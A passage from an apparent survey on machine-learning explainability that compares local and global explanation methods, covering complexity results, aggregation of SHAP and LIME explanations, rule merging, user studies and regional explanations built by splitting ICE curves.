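Local explanations were rated higher for clarity, helping someone act, and suiting the task, where they averaged 4.20 against 3.61 for global explanations. Global explanations were rated higher for transparency (3.60 against 2.91), faithfulness to the model (4.91 against 4.08), and encouraging an appropriate level of trust. Language models gave these ratings, so the scores don't measure how well people understood the explanations. But they do suggest that which kind of method looks better can depend on the choice of test.

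It is hard to say how much evaluation contributes to the dominance of local methods. Researchers may develop local methods because these are easy to test, or they may test local methods because so many already exist. The medical studies counted by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues are consistent with both explanations.

### The size of a faithful global account

Approximating x² to within 0.01 across the range took ten straight segments. A grid with ten segments per feature has 100 cells for two features and 10 billion for ten. Rao proves that, in the worst case, the size of an accurate global explanation grows exponentially with the number of features, even if the model's predictions never change faster than a fixed rate.

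Many models are much easier to describe than the worst case. If a model adds up the squares of ten features, ten segments per feature are enough, or 100 in total. The exponential growth comes from interactions, because when features interact, the effect of one has to be described separately for each combination of the others. Real data also tend to occupy only a small part of the input space, which Rao uses to derive tighter bounds.

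Computers can handle far more complex explanations than readers can. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites psychological research in which people could handle only four or five interacting variables. Even four features with five possible values each have 625 combinations. A developer can shorten a global explanation by accepting more errors, or give readers a tool that retrieves only the parts they ask about.

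Local explanations can also be too long, for example when an exact list of the features behind one prediction contains dozens of them. But an explanation of one refusal can leave out every rule that applies only to other applicants, while a faithful global explanation has to include them all.

### Which kind is harder to compute

For several kinds of explanation, theorists have proved that explaining a whole model takes no more computation than explaining one prediction.

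Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study explanations that come with a guarantee. A set of features is locally sufficient if fixing those features at their values in one case guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible case. Researchers look for small sets because small sets are easier to read.

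Suppose a model outputs the majority of three bits. For the input (1,1,0) the output is 1, and the first two bits are sufficient because two ones already make a majority. They are not globally sufficient, because when they differ, the third bit decides the output. The same is true of every other pair, so globally all three bits are needed.

A globally sufficient set is also sufficient for each single case, so the smallest local set is never larger than the smallest global one. This matches Rao's result that local explanations can be simpler. Finding the smallest local set can still take longer than finding the smallest global one, because there may be so many candidates. In a majority vote of three bits, any two are sufficient for the input (1,1,1). With 21 bits that are all ones, any 11 are sufficient, which gives 352,716 sets of the same size. Symmetry makes the answer obvious here, but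 in a less regular model an algorithm might have to search through a similar number of sets.

Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set of features, where minimal means that no feature can be dropped. Suppose that S and T are both globally sufficient. Changing the features outside S doesn't change the output. Changing the features outside T afterwards doesn't either, because T is sufficient for every input, including the altered one. Together, the two steps can change every feature except those in both S and T, so the shared features are sufficient by themselves. The second step can fail if T is only locally sufficient, because its guarantee covers only inputs that keep the original values of T's features, and the first step may have changed some of them.

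An algorithm can therefore always find the smallest globally sufficient set by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one by one, in any order. In the local version, the order affects the result, and the algorithm may stop at a larger set than necessary.

The paper compares local and global versions of five tasks for three kinds of model with yes-or-no features. A feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it, and necessary if every sufficient set contains it. "Same" in the table means both versions are in the same complexity class, though their running times may differ.

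| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | global harder | same | same |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | global harder | local harder | local harder |
| Decide whether a feature is redundant | same | local harder | local harder |
| Decide whether a feature is necessary | same | same | global harder |
| Count how often a set preserves the prediction | same | same | same |

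The local version is harder in four of the fifteen combinations, and the global version is harder in three. These results rely on standard assumptions in computer science, such as that P does not equal NP. Roughly, this means that some problems have answers that a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly.

Local explanations are commonly believed to be easier to compute than global ones, and for linear models they are. To explain a single prediction, an algorithm can calculate how much each feature contributes, then select the largest contributions until the remaining features could no longer reverse the result. A global explanation is harder because it must cover every input, and a feature with a tiny weight may still matter for an unusual one.

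Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 10 points, all weights are whole numbers, and one feature is worth 1 point. That feature matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 9. If the others are worth 4, 6, 7 and 12 points, no combination does, so the feature never affects a decision. If the 6 were a 5, the 1-point feature would sometimes be decisive, because 4 and 5 add up to 9. Checking whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases. So even a formula that fits on one line can have global properties that are hard to compute.

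In a decision tree, the features on the path to a prediction already form a locally sufficient set, but finding the smallest such set is hard. The smallest globally sufficient set is easier to find. An algorithm can check whether any two of the tree's end points with different outputs could share the same values of the chosen features.

For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is hard in both the local and global versions, but the local one is harder. Verification software can try to prove that a given set is sufficient, although each proof may take a long time. Finding the smallest global set takes about one proof per feature, but for the smallest local set, the number of proofs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

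The global set is easier to find in these models partly because it contains less information. It consists of every feature that could change the output for at least one possible input. If a model uses all of its 60 features somewhere, the explanation lists all 60 without showing which of them matter often.

### Guarantees that allow exceptions

The set of features can be smaller if the guarantee only has to hold with a certain probability. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) score a set of features by the probability that a random input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction as the original input. The global score is the average of this probability over all inputs.

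A larger set of bits can have a lower local score. In the majority vote, suppose each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A random input that shares the first bit of (1,1,0) has the same output 75 percent of the time. If it must also share the third bit, which is 0, this falls to 50 percent, because a 0 counts against the output of 1.

Adding a feature never lowers the global score, which is 50 percent with no bits, 62.5 percent with one, 75 percent with two and 100 percent with all three. An extra feature can be misleading for one input, but it divides the inputs into smaller groups whose outputs are, on average, at least as uniform as before.

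This makes the global search easier. An algorithm can remove features one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the score least, and stop when removing any other feature would take the score below the required threshold. Because a smaller set never has a higher global score, removing several of the remaining features at once would also take the score below the threshold. In the local case, the score may still meet the threshold after two features are removed together, even if it doesn't after either is removed alone, so the algorithm can stop too early.

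*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this search is fast for decision trees with independent features. If the score is an average over a fixed dataset, the search is also fast for any model that gives predictions quickly, including a neural network. Unless P equals NP, the corresponding local task has no fast algorithm for decision trees, neural networks, or tree ensembles such as random forests.

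The search finds a set that can't be reduced further, but a smaller set may exist. At a threshold of 75 percent, for example, any two of the three bits are enough, so the minimal global set is no longer unique. For neural networks and tree ensembles with independent features, a similar algorithm can find a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest, where the factor depends on the dataset. No fast algorithm can guarantee any such bound for a local set, even if the dataset has only one row.

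The guarantee for neural networks covers only the dataset, which is a practical weakness. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* offers an alternative when features are independent and every combination of values is possible. Its algorithm runs the black box on chosen inputs and breaks the model's behaviour into components, each depending on a particular group of features. It keeps the large components and uses them to select at most k features. With high probability, the score of this set is close to the best possible for that size.

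The running time grows only moderately with the total number of features but steeply with k, the number of features selected. It includes the factor (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take and ε is the permitted shortfall in the score. For three values, four selected features and a shortfall of 0.1, this factor is about 200 million. In tests on neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than a simpler step-by-step search, especially for larger k, because it could detect interactions the simpler search missed.

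Local and global Shapley values differ less in how hard they are to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) study several versions that fill in absent features in different ways. They prove that two common versions are fast to compute, both locally and globally, for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. For neural networks, even the simplest version is hard to compute.

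Their global value is a plain average of the local values, so positive and negative values cancel out. In the loan example, this average would be zero for both features, so it could not rank them. The loan ranking averaged absolute values instead, which is also quick to compute if the local values are.

Computational difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for the popularity of local methods. LIME and the widely used sampling version of SHAP approximate an answer from a limited number of model runs, with no guarantee of its accuracy, instead of solving the hard local problems. Global methods can also approximate, as a partial dependence plot does when it averages over a sample of applicants.

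## Building a summary out of many single explanations

Local explanations are easy to produce in large numbers, so the most common way to get a global explanation is to compute local ones for many cases and combine them. An analyst can average them, plot them all, show a few typical ones, merge them into rules, or sort them into groups. All of these methods lose some information, and some lose the information the reader needs.

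### Averaging and plotting Shapley values

The usual SHAP importance chart ranks features by their mean absolute attribution, as in the loan example. For feature i, this is the mean of |φᵢ(x)| over all cases x in a sample, where φᵢ(x) is the feature's attribution for case x.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) made such charts practical for models built from decision trees. Their algorithm, TreeExplainer, computes exact Shapley values fast enough to cover a whole dataset. They estimate that methods that treat the model as a black box would have taken almost two days of processor time on their kidney disease data, which has 333 features and 10,745 patient visits.

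An average doesn't distinguish a large, rare effect from a small, common one. A feature that moves one prediction in 100 by 10 points has the same importance as a feature that moves every prediction by 0.1. Lundberg and colleagues therefore also plot all the values. Their summary plot has a row for each feature, with a dot for each case. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

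Lundberg and colleagues drew this plot for a model of the risk of death, trained on 14,407 people. Many medical tests had long tails of dots on the right, so a feature with low average importance could still matter a great deal for a few people. The rare, large effects always raised the predicted risk. They say this implies that people with abnormal test results have many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

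A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. Each case is a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. If the feature interacts with others, cases with the same value have different attributions, so the dots spread out vertically. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A partial dependence plot would have shown only the average effect.

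The same approach can explain a model's errors if the true outcomes are known. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital data to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years. They swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of how much the "room 6" feature contributed to the error showed when the swap began. Another of these plots revealed a real, temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

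### Choosing a few cases to show

Some readers prefer examples to charts. Ribeiro and colleagues designed submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small number of cases whose LIME explanations together cover the most important features.

The procedure starts with a table W that has a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, without its sign. For text, the importance of feature j is the square root of its column total:

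Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some case i in V]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage, where B is the number of explanations the reader is willing to look at.

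Suppose a model classifies film reviews, and the explanations of three reviews have these weights:

| | boring | slow | funny | cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Importance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Review 1 covers "boring" and "slow", so its coverage is 5, compared with 3 for each of the others. If B is 2, the algorithm picks review 1 first. It then picks review 3, which adds 3, over review 2, which adds nothing because the reader has already seen "boring".

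A greedy algorithm picks, at each step, the case that adds the most coverage. No known algorithm always finds the best set quickly, but the greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with online workers who had to choose between two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier relied on accidental clues, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. It was right on 94.0 percent of messages from the original source but only 57.3 percent of new web pages. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. The workers saw explanations of six documents, chosen either by the algorithm or at random, with 100 workers in each condition. They were more likely to identify the classifier that did better on the web pages when the algorithm had chosen the documents.

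This shows that the choice of examples matters, but random selection is a weak baseline. The test also doesn't show whether the importance formula identifies the right features.

### Which words matter overall

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested that formula directly. Their concern was that it adds up a word's weights over all documents, which favours common words. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 900 documents, its importance is √9 = 3. If "excellent" has a weight of 0.5 in 10 documents, its importance is √5, or about 2.2, so it ranks below "the".

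Researchers have proposed two alternatives to LIME's measure of a word's overall importance. One is the word's average weight in the documents where it occurs, which is 0.01 for "the" and 0.5 for "excellent". The other multiplies LIME's importance by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how concentrated the word's importance is in one class. A word that matters equally for every class gets a factor near 0.

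The experiment used two neural networks. One classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85 percent accuracy. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 75 percent accuracy. For each ranking, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from the test documents, starting with the highest-ranked word in each, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They deleted up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post. If a ranking is good, the first few deletions should lower the probability a lot.

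Deleting words in order of LIME's importance did only slightly better than deleting them at random, and no better for the first few words. The plain average and the class-weighted average both did clearly better than LIME's importance. The plain average was slightly ahead on reviews, while the class-weighted average led by a wider margin on newsgroup posts. The posts cover 20 topics, and a plain average hides the fact that a word can be decisive for one topic and irrelevant to the rest.

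So the same local explanations can produce a useful ranking or a nearly useless one, depending on the formula used to combine them. The experiment covers only LIME, two models and text data, and deleting words creates unnatural sentences that the models may handle oddly. The plain average can also put a word at the top of the ranking even if it occurs in only one document.

### Merging rules

When the local explanations are rules, an analyst can try to merge them into a shorter set that covers the whole dataset. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposed this as an alternative to training a global surrogate. The method groups similar local rules into a tree, then selects a set that balances fidelity against the number and size of the rules.

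Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, developed a method of this kind. Setzu, in *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*, describes how it repeats three steps:

1. It sorts pairs of explanations by similarity.
2. It merges a similar pair. If two rules predict the same outcome, it joins their ranges, so that ages 15 to 20 and ages 25 to 40 become ages 15 to 40. If they predict different outcomes, it cuts the overlap out of one of them, so that ages 30 to 40 and ages 20 to 35 become ages 30 to 40 and ages 20 to 30.
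3. It checks whether the merged rules are a better compromise between fidelity and simplicity, and keeps the merge only if they are.

Joining rules can extend them to cases that no local explanation covered. In the example, neither original rule applied to people between 20 and 25. The check in step 3 can catch a mistake in that range only if the data include people of that age.

Setzu reports tests with eight black boxes on three public datasets and a set of fraud records from the Italian Ministry of Economics. The table compares GLocalX with the full set of unmerged local rules and with three readable models trained directly on the whole dataset, including CPAR, which learns a list of rules.

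| Explanation | Fidelity (%) | Number of rules | Average rule length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 85.1 | 8.5 | 4.28 |
| Pruned decision tree | 85.5 | 29.1 | 2.64 |
| CPAR | 86.6 | 91.6 | 3.06 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5 | 1,036.5 | 6.60 |
| Local rules, unmerged | 76.8 | 2,660.2 | 4.14 |

The unmerged local rules are the longest explanation and the least faithful, probably because many of them contradict each other outside the cases they were meant for. Merging them makes the explanation much shorter and more faithful, but all three directly trained models still have slightly higher fidelity. The advantage of starting from local explanations is therefore that the list of rules is short, although each rule is longer than those of the pruned tree.

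*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from attributions. For each predicted class, it finds groups of features that are often important together. It then draws the smallest box around the cases that share such a group, for example incomes from 20,000 to 35,000 and two to four missed payments. If the box contains too many cases from other classes, a decision tree splits it. A greedy algorithm like LIME's then selects a few boxes that cover the class. Because each box fits tightly around real cases, the rules never extend beyond the most extreme ones.

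Two equally accurate models can make the same predictions for different reasons, and one may be easier to explain than the other. Müller and colleagues therefore trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, which produces local rules and can also select a set of them as a global explanation. With the same number of rules, CFIRE did better on average on 13 of the 14 datasets. Anchors did better on 8 when the number of rules was not limited, but it needed up to three times as many rules as CFIRE.

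CFIRE runs with three local methods (LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and a gradient method) and keeps the rule set that imitates the model most accurately. Müller and colleagues found that the choice of local method can strongly affect the quality of the rules. A global summary therefore depends on the method used to produce the local explanations, just as van der Linden and colleagues found that it depends on the formula used to combine them.

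### Sorting cases by their explanations

An analyst can also treat each case's attributions as its coordinates and look for clusters. Ordinary clustering groups people with similar features, so it has to compare kilograms with years and may give weight to features that the model doesn't use. Attributions are all in the units of the prediction, and features that don't affect the prediction get values near zero. When Lundberg and colleagues clustered people in the mortality data this way, they found groups whose members had similar predicted risks for similar reasons.

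For images, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. SpRAy clusters heatmaps that mark the important parts of each picture. A separate cluster may reveal that the model uses an unintended clue for some pictures, but a person still has to inspect the cluster to identify the clue.

### Two models with the same chart

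Consider two models whose features x₁ and x₂ can each be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely:

f = x₁ · x₂

g = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

Both models predict 0 on average and 1 for the case (1, 1). Under g, revealing either feature raises the expected prediction from 0 to ½, and revealing the other raises it to 1, so each feature has an attribution of ½.

Under f, revealing x₁ = 1 first leaves the prediction at 0, because x₂ is still equally likely to make the product 1 or −1. Revealing x₂ = 1 then raises the prediction to 1. In this order x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, and in the other order the values are reversed. The average is again ½ for each feature.

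| x₁ | x₂ | f | Attributions under f | g | Attributions under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | ½, −½ |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −½, −½ | 0 | −½, ½ |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 | −½, −½ |

Every attribution in the table is ½ or −½, so both features have a mean absolute attribution of ½ in both models. The local explanation of (1, 1) and the global importance chart are therefore the same for f and g. But if x₁ changes to −1, the prediction falls to −1 under f and only to 0 under g. A lender that approved scores of 0 or more would refuse this applicant under f and approve them under g.

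This person has correct local and global explanations, but they still don't show what would happen if one feature changed. Offering both is not enough if neither shows interactions.

Showing a few well-chosen cases may not help either. If submodular pick uses these attributions, each case covers both features, so after the first pick no other case adds coverage, even one that would reveal the difference.

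Partial dependence plots do distinguish the two models. The plot for x₁ rises from −½ to ½ under g but is flat at 0 under f. It is flat because raising x₁ from −1 to 1 adds 2 to f's prediction when x₂ is 1 and subtracts 2 when x₂ is −1, and these effects cancel out in the average. A reader who saw only the flat line could wrongly conclude that x₁ has no effect under f. Herbinger uses "aggregation bias" to describe how global summaries can mislead when a feature's local effects differ.

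An analyst can detect interactions by comparing a feature's mean absolute Shapley value with its partial dependence plot. If the features are independent, and the value is high but the plot is flat, the feature's influence must come from interactions.

The full set of local explanations also shows the difference between f and g. In a summary plot for g, all dots with a high x₁ are on the right and all those with a low x₁ are on the left, while for f, dots with high and low values appear on both sides. Averaging the absolute values removes this information. Splitting the cases by the value of x₂ would also show the interaction, as would a method that gives interactions their own attributions.

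### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Scientists often use mean absolute Shapley values to decide which features to drop from a model. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) that this can go wrong even when a feature's Shapley value is zero for every case in the data.

The problem arises because the common version of SHAP fills in absent features with values from all cases, which can create combinations that never occur in reality. The model's behaviour on those combinations then affects the explanations of real cases.

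For example, suppose a model predicts x₁(1 − 4x₂²), and the data contain only four equally common cases: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The predictions are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the prediction equals x₁ for every real case.

The average prediction is 0. To explain the case (1, 0), SHAP first reveals x₁ = 1 and fills in x₂ from the data. Half the time x₂ is 0 and the model returns 1. Otherwise x₂ is 1 or −1 and the model returns −3, although no real case has this combination of values. The expected prediction therefore falls from 0 to −1. In the other order, SHAP reveals x₂ = 0 first, which leaves the expected prediction at 0, and then x₁ = 1 raises it to 1. x₁'s contributions, −1 and 1, average to 0, so SHAP gives all the credit to x₂.

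The same happens in the other cases. The importance chart shows 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂, but an analyst who dropped x₁ could no longer tell a prediction of 1 from a prediction of −1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the Shapley values, so that the sample also includes the unusual combinations. In the example, both features then have a mean absolute Shapley value of ½. They prove that if a feature's mean absolute value is small after shuffling, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the popular sampling version of SHAP, even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

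The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a feature can have a high average after shuffling even if it matters only for combinations of values that never occur. The shuffled chart is therefore a good test of whether a feature is safe to drop, but it may not accurately describe how the model treats real people.

The choice of cases matters even without such strange combinations. In the loan example, the ranking of the two features reversed when fewer applicants had missed a payment. An importance chart should therefore specify the cases it averages over and the data used to fill in absent features.

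### Errors that do not average out

Most local explanations of black boxes are estimates. Their random errors usually shrink when an analyst averages over many cases, but not when the analyst averages absolute values. Suppose a feature has no effect, and sampling gives it an attribution of 0.1 for half the cases and −0.1 for the rest. The mean absolute value is 0.1, however many cases there are. The same errors would not change the average for a feature whose true attribution is always 0.5, because 0.6 and 0.4 average to 0.5. Noise therefore makes weak features look more important relative to strong ones. Exact algorithms such as TreeExplainer avoid this problem.

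Inconsistent local explanations can also cause problems for methods that merge or cluster them. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) points out that local explanations are usually generated independently, so two very similar cases can get inconsistent ones. A clustering algorithm may then separate cases that the model treats alike. An analyst can test for this by rerunning the local method with different random samples and checking whether the clusters change.

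### What people do with the summaries

In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) tested whether combined explanations help people find a fault in a model. Their 100 participants compared two models of house prices that were about 82 and 88 percent accurate. The more accurate model was biased and tended to predict lower prices for larger houses.

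The participants were split into four groups of 25. Two groups saw a table of individual houses, with or without local explanations. The other two saw histograms that combined many houses, again with or without explanations. The histograms compared subsets, such as correct and incorrect predictions, so they kept much more information than a single average for each feature.

Krause and colleagues conclude that combined explanations helped people detect the bias significantly more often than individual ones did, and that individual explanations may even have hurt performance. Their p-values for bias detection, 0.036 and 0.031, are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither would pass the 0.025 threshold that a standard correction for two comparisons requires. The study was also a work in progress, so its results justify a larger test but are weaker evidence that the effect is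 real.

A quarter of the people who noticed the bias kept their earlier view of which model to trust. One participant wrote that if the data supported a result, it was "more trustworthy than my common sense".

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied experienced developers. They first interviewed ten, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, even though some knew that these rankings could overlook rare but influential features. Seven of the ten then took part in a second study, in which they examined a model with the usual ranking and afterwards with three more:

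- the range, which is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attribution;
- the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5 percent;
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most important.

These rankings can differ a lot. In a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by the mean, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34 percent.

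Five of the seven developers used such disagreements to investigate the model or look for bugs. One of them, working with a model of survival, noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an unrealistic value that suggested missing or mistyped data. The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the usual ranking had encouraged developers to concentrate on a few features.

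Both versions of the material included plots of every attribution, so the developers could have found much of this information from the start. This suggests that including a detailed plot may not be enough to correct a simple chart. Several participants also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long, and one said that people in industry could easily skip them when short of time.

The study can't show whether the developers gained a more accurate understanding, because it recorded their comments but didn't test their predictions about the model. It also had only seven participants, who all saw the single ranking first and spent about an hour on the task. More rankings also don't reveal every kind of difference. All four statistics are identical for f and g: each feature has a mean absolute attribution of ½, has a range and typical range of 1, and ranks in the top three in every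 case.

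## Explaining groups of similar cases

When a flat average curve hides opposite effects, an analyst can often reveal them by dividing the cases into groups and explaining each group separately. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, calls the result a regional explanation. In the paper's bike-hire example, the global explanation is that higher temperatures bring more riders. The regional explanation is that they do so at weekends but matter less on weekdays.

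In Britton's definition, an algorithm first finds a region of the data where the model treats many cases alike and describes that region briefly. The explanation then describes what the model does there.

LIME also describes a model over a region, which an analyst can widen. But the region stays centred on one case, and the analyst sets its edge by choosing a distance, whether or not the model's behaviour changes there. A regional explanation instead comes with a rule for which cases it includes, such as "weekends", so a reader can check whether it covers another case.

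An analyst can also filter the data, for example to applicants under 30, and draw the usual global plots for that group. But the model may treat people of 29 and 31 alike, or treat two halves of the under-30s in opposite ways. Britton's definition requires only one of its two parts, so these plots strictly count as regional too. The practical difference is whether the boundary comes from the model's behaviour or from the analyst's interest. A regulator who wants to know how a model treats women has to choose the group in advance.

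### Three procedures with different answers

*Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) lists three ways to explain a group of similar cases. An analyst can train a new model on the group and explain that model, average the original model's predictions over the group, or average the explanations of those predictions.

The three can disagree even for the model f = x₁ · x₂, where each feature is 1 or −1. Suppose that f predicts the outcomes perfectly, and take the group with x₂ = 1:

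- A new model trained on this group gives all the credit to x₁, because x₂ never varies.
- The average prediction is 0, the same as for the whole dataset, so the group doesn't look unusual.
- The original Shapley values are ½ or −½ for both features, so averaging their absolute values gives x₁ and x₂ equal credit.

Retraining on the group alone produces a different model, and explaining that model can hide a fault in the original. If a lender's model underrates self-employed people, a model trained only on self-employed applicants may not. Average predictions can show that a group scores low but not why. Averaging the explanations of individual cases does explain the original model, but Shapley values normally compare each case with the whole dataset. If the analyst recalculates them with only the group as the reference, x₁ gets a value of 1 or −1 and x₂ gets 0.

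Cavus and colleagues average explanations and call the results "glocal", a word Setzu and colleagues had used for merging local rules into global ones. Their model, trained on 315,430 shots in five European football leagues, estimates the chance that a shot becomes a goal. For each of five young players, they averaged the curves that show how this estimate changes with distance and angle. They judged the scoring potential of Mathys Tel, who had taken 20 shots in the season studied, to be slightly better than that of the others.

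This conclusion goes too far, because the model has no feature for who takes the shot. Two players' curves can differ only because their chances differ in other ways, such as the pass before the shot or whether the shot is a header. The curves therefore describe the chances a player gets, not the player's skill. The predictions also don't track results closely. For the French club Lille, the estimate averaged 0.267 per shot when the club won the league and 0.295 the next season, when it finished tenth.

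### Splitting where the curves disagree

Players and teams are groups defined in advance. VINE discovers new groups by taking one feature at a time and clustering its ICE curves by slope. It then finds the single yes-or-no rule that best separates each cluster from the other cases, and merges clusters with nearly identical rules. In the bike data, VINE found that the usual rush-hour peaks are much weaker on non-working days.

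Britton checked the rules against a standard measure of interaction strength. In three datasets, the feature named in a rule was among the three strongest interaction partners 61 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 30 percent by chance. So the rules usually identify real interactions, though often not the strongest.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, point out that VINE requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, and that its rules can overlap because it finds each one separately. In their simulation, two clusters matched the strongest interaction, but starting with five produced groups that still mixed different effects. REPID avoids this by searching for the rules directly, so each split creates two separate groups.

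Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, extend the search to several features at once, so that one set of groups serves all the plots. Their method, GADGET, works as follows when it uses ICE curves:

1. Compute each case's ICE curve and subtract the curve's own average. Cases with the same effect but different overall predictions then have the same curve.
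2. Measure how much the curves in a group disagree. If hᵢ(v) is the centred curve of case i at the value v, and h̄(v) is the group's average, the disagreement is R = Σᵥ Σᵢ (hᵢ(v) − h̄(v))².
3. For each candidate feature and threshold, divide the cases in two and add up the disagreement in both halves. Keep the split with the lowest total.
4. Repeat inside each new group. Stop when the groups become too small, the splits reach a chosen depth, or the next split would help much less than the one before.

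We can apply this to f = x₁ · x₂ by adding a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores, and assuming that all eight combinations of 1 and −1 are equally common. We want to know how x₁ affects the prediction, and we can split on x₂ or x₃. The curve for x₁ rises from −1 to 1 when x₂ is 1 and falls from 1 to −1 when x₂ is −1. All eight curves differ from the flat average by 1 at both values of x₁, so R = 8 × 2 × 1² = 16.

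Splitting on x₃ leaves two rising and two falling curves in each half, so the disagreement R stays at 8 + 8 = 16. Splitting on x₂ puts all the rising curves in one half and all the falling ones in the other, which reduces R to 0. Two accurate average curves, with slopes of +1 and −1, then replace the single flat one.

The result is less tidy if x₂ can take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. A split at 0 gives average slopes of +½ and −½, although the individual slopes range from −1 to 1. The split removes three quarters of the disagreement. Splitting each half at its midpoint removes three quarters of what remains, so four groups leave about 6 percent of the original disagreement. When an interaction changes gradually, the analyst has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

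GADGET can use other local effects instead of ICE curves. If it uses Shapley values, it has to recalculate them inside each new group to find complicated interactions. In a simulation with five true groups, it typically found all five when it recalculated the values and only two when it didn't.

### What a split adds

In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) provide software that selects which splits are worth showing. They demonstrate it on a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. Adding up the effects from one curve per feature accounts for 70.3 percent of the variance in the network's predictions. Including the splits that the software selects raises this to 90.2 percent.

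Nearly all of the gain comes from splitting the curve for hour of the day. Before any split, the individual curves typically differ from the average by 96 rentals. The first split separates working days, which have two commuting peaks, from non-working days, which have one leisure peak. Effector then splits non-working days by temperature and working days by year, which reduces the typical difference to 55 rentals. Together these splits raise the share of variance reproduced by 18.7 percentage points, while splitting the temperature curve adds only 1.1.

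The software also rejects redundant splits. Splitting the working-day curve would add 5.5 points by itself but nothing once the hour curve has been split, because both splits describe the same interaction. This test is useful because a split can make curves more uniform without adding new information.

Gkolemis and colleagues report a figure of 90.2 percent, which measures how well a computer can predict the network's output from the accepted curves, but they describe it as how much of the model's behaviour someone who studies the curves understands. Britton, who uses a similar test for VINE, more cautiously calls such a score an "information ceiling", an upper limit on what a person could learn from the plots.

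Few analysts have had such tools. In July 2026, Gkolemis and colleagues compared Effector with nine other Python packages and found that only one of the nine, which was research code, drew regional curves for automatically chosen groups. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses similar splits to build a model that people can read region by region. The method takes its splits from an already trained black box, so it can't find interactions that the black box missed.

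### Grouping cases by their explanations

Splitting on ICE curves works one interaction at a time, while other methods group cases by their whole list of attributions, as Lundberg and colleagues did with the mortality data. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is an interactive tool that lets data scientists do this. It compresses the attributions into fewer dimensions, clusters them and shows each case as a dot on a map. The analyst can then change the clusters, for example by drawing a line around some dots to make a new group. Chan and colleagues thus judge a group by how well it suits the analyst's purpose.

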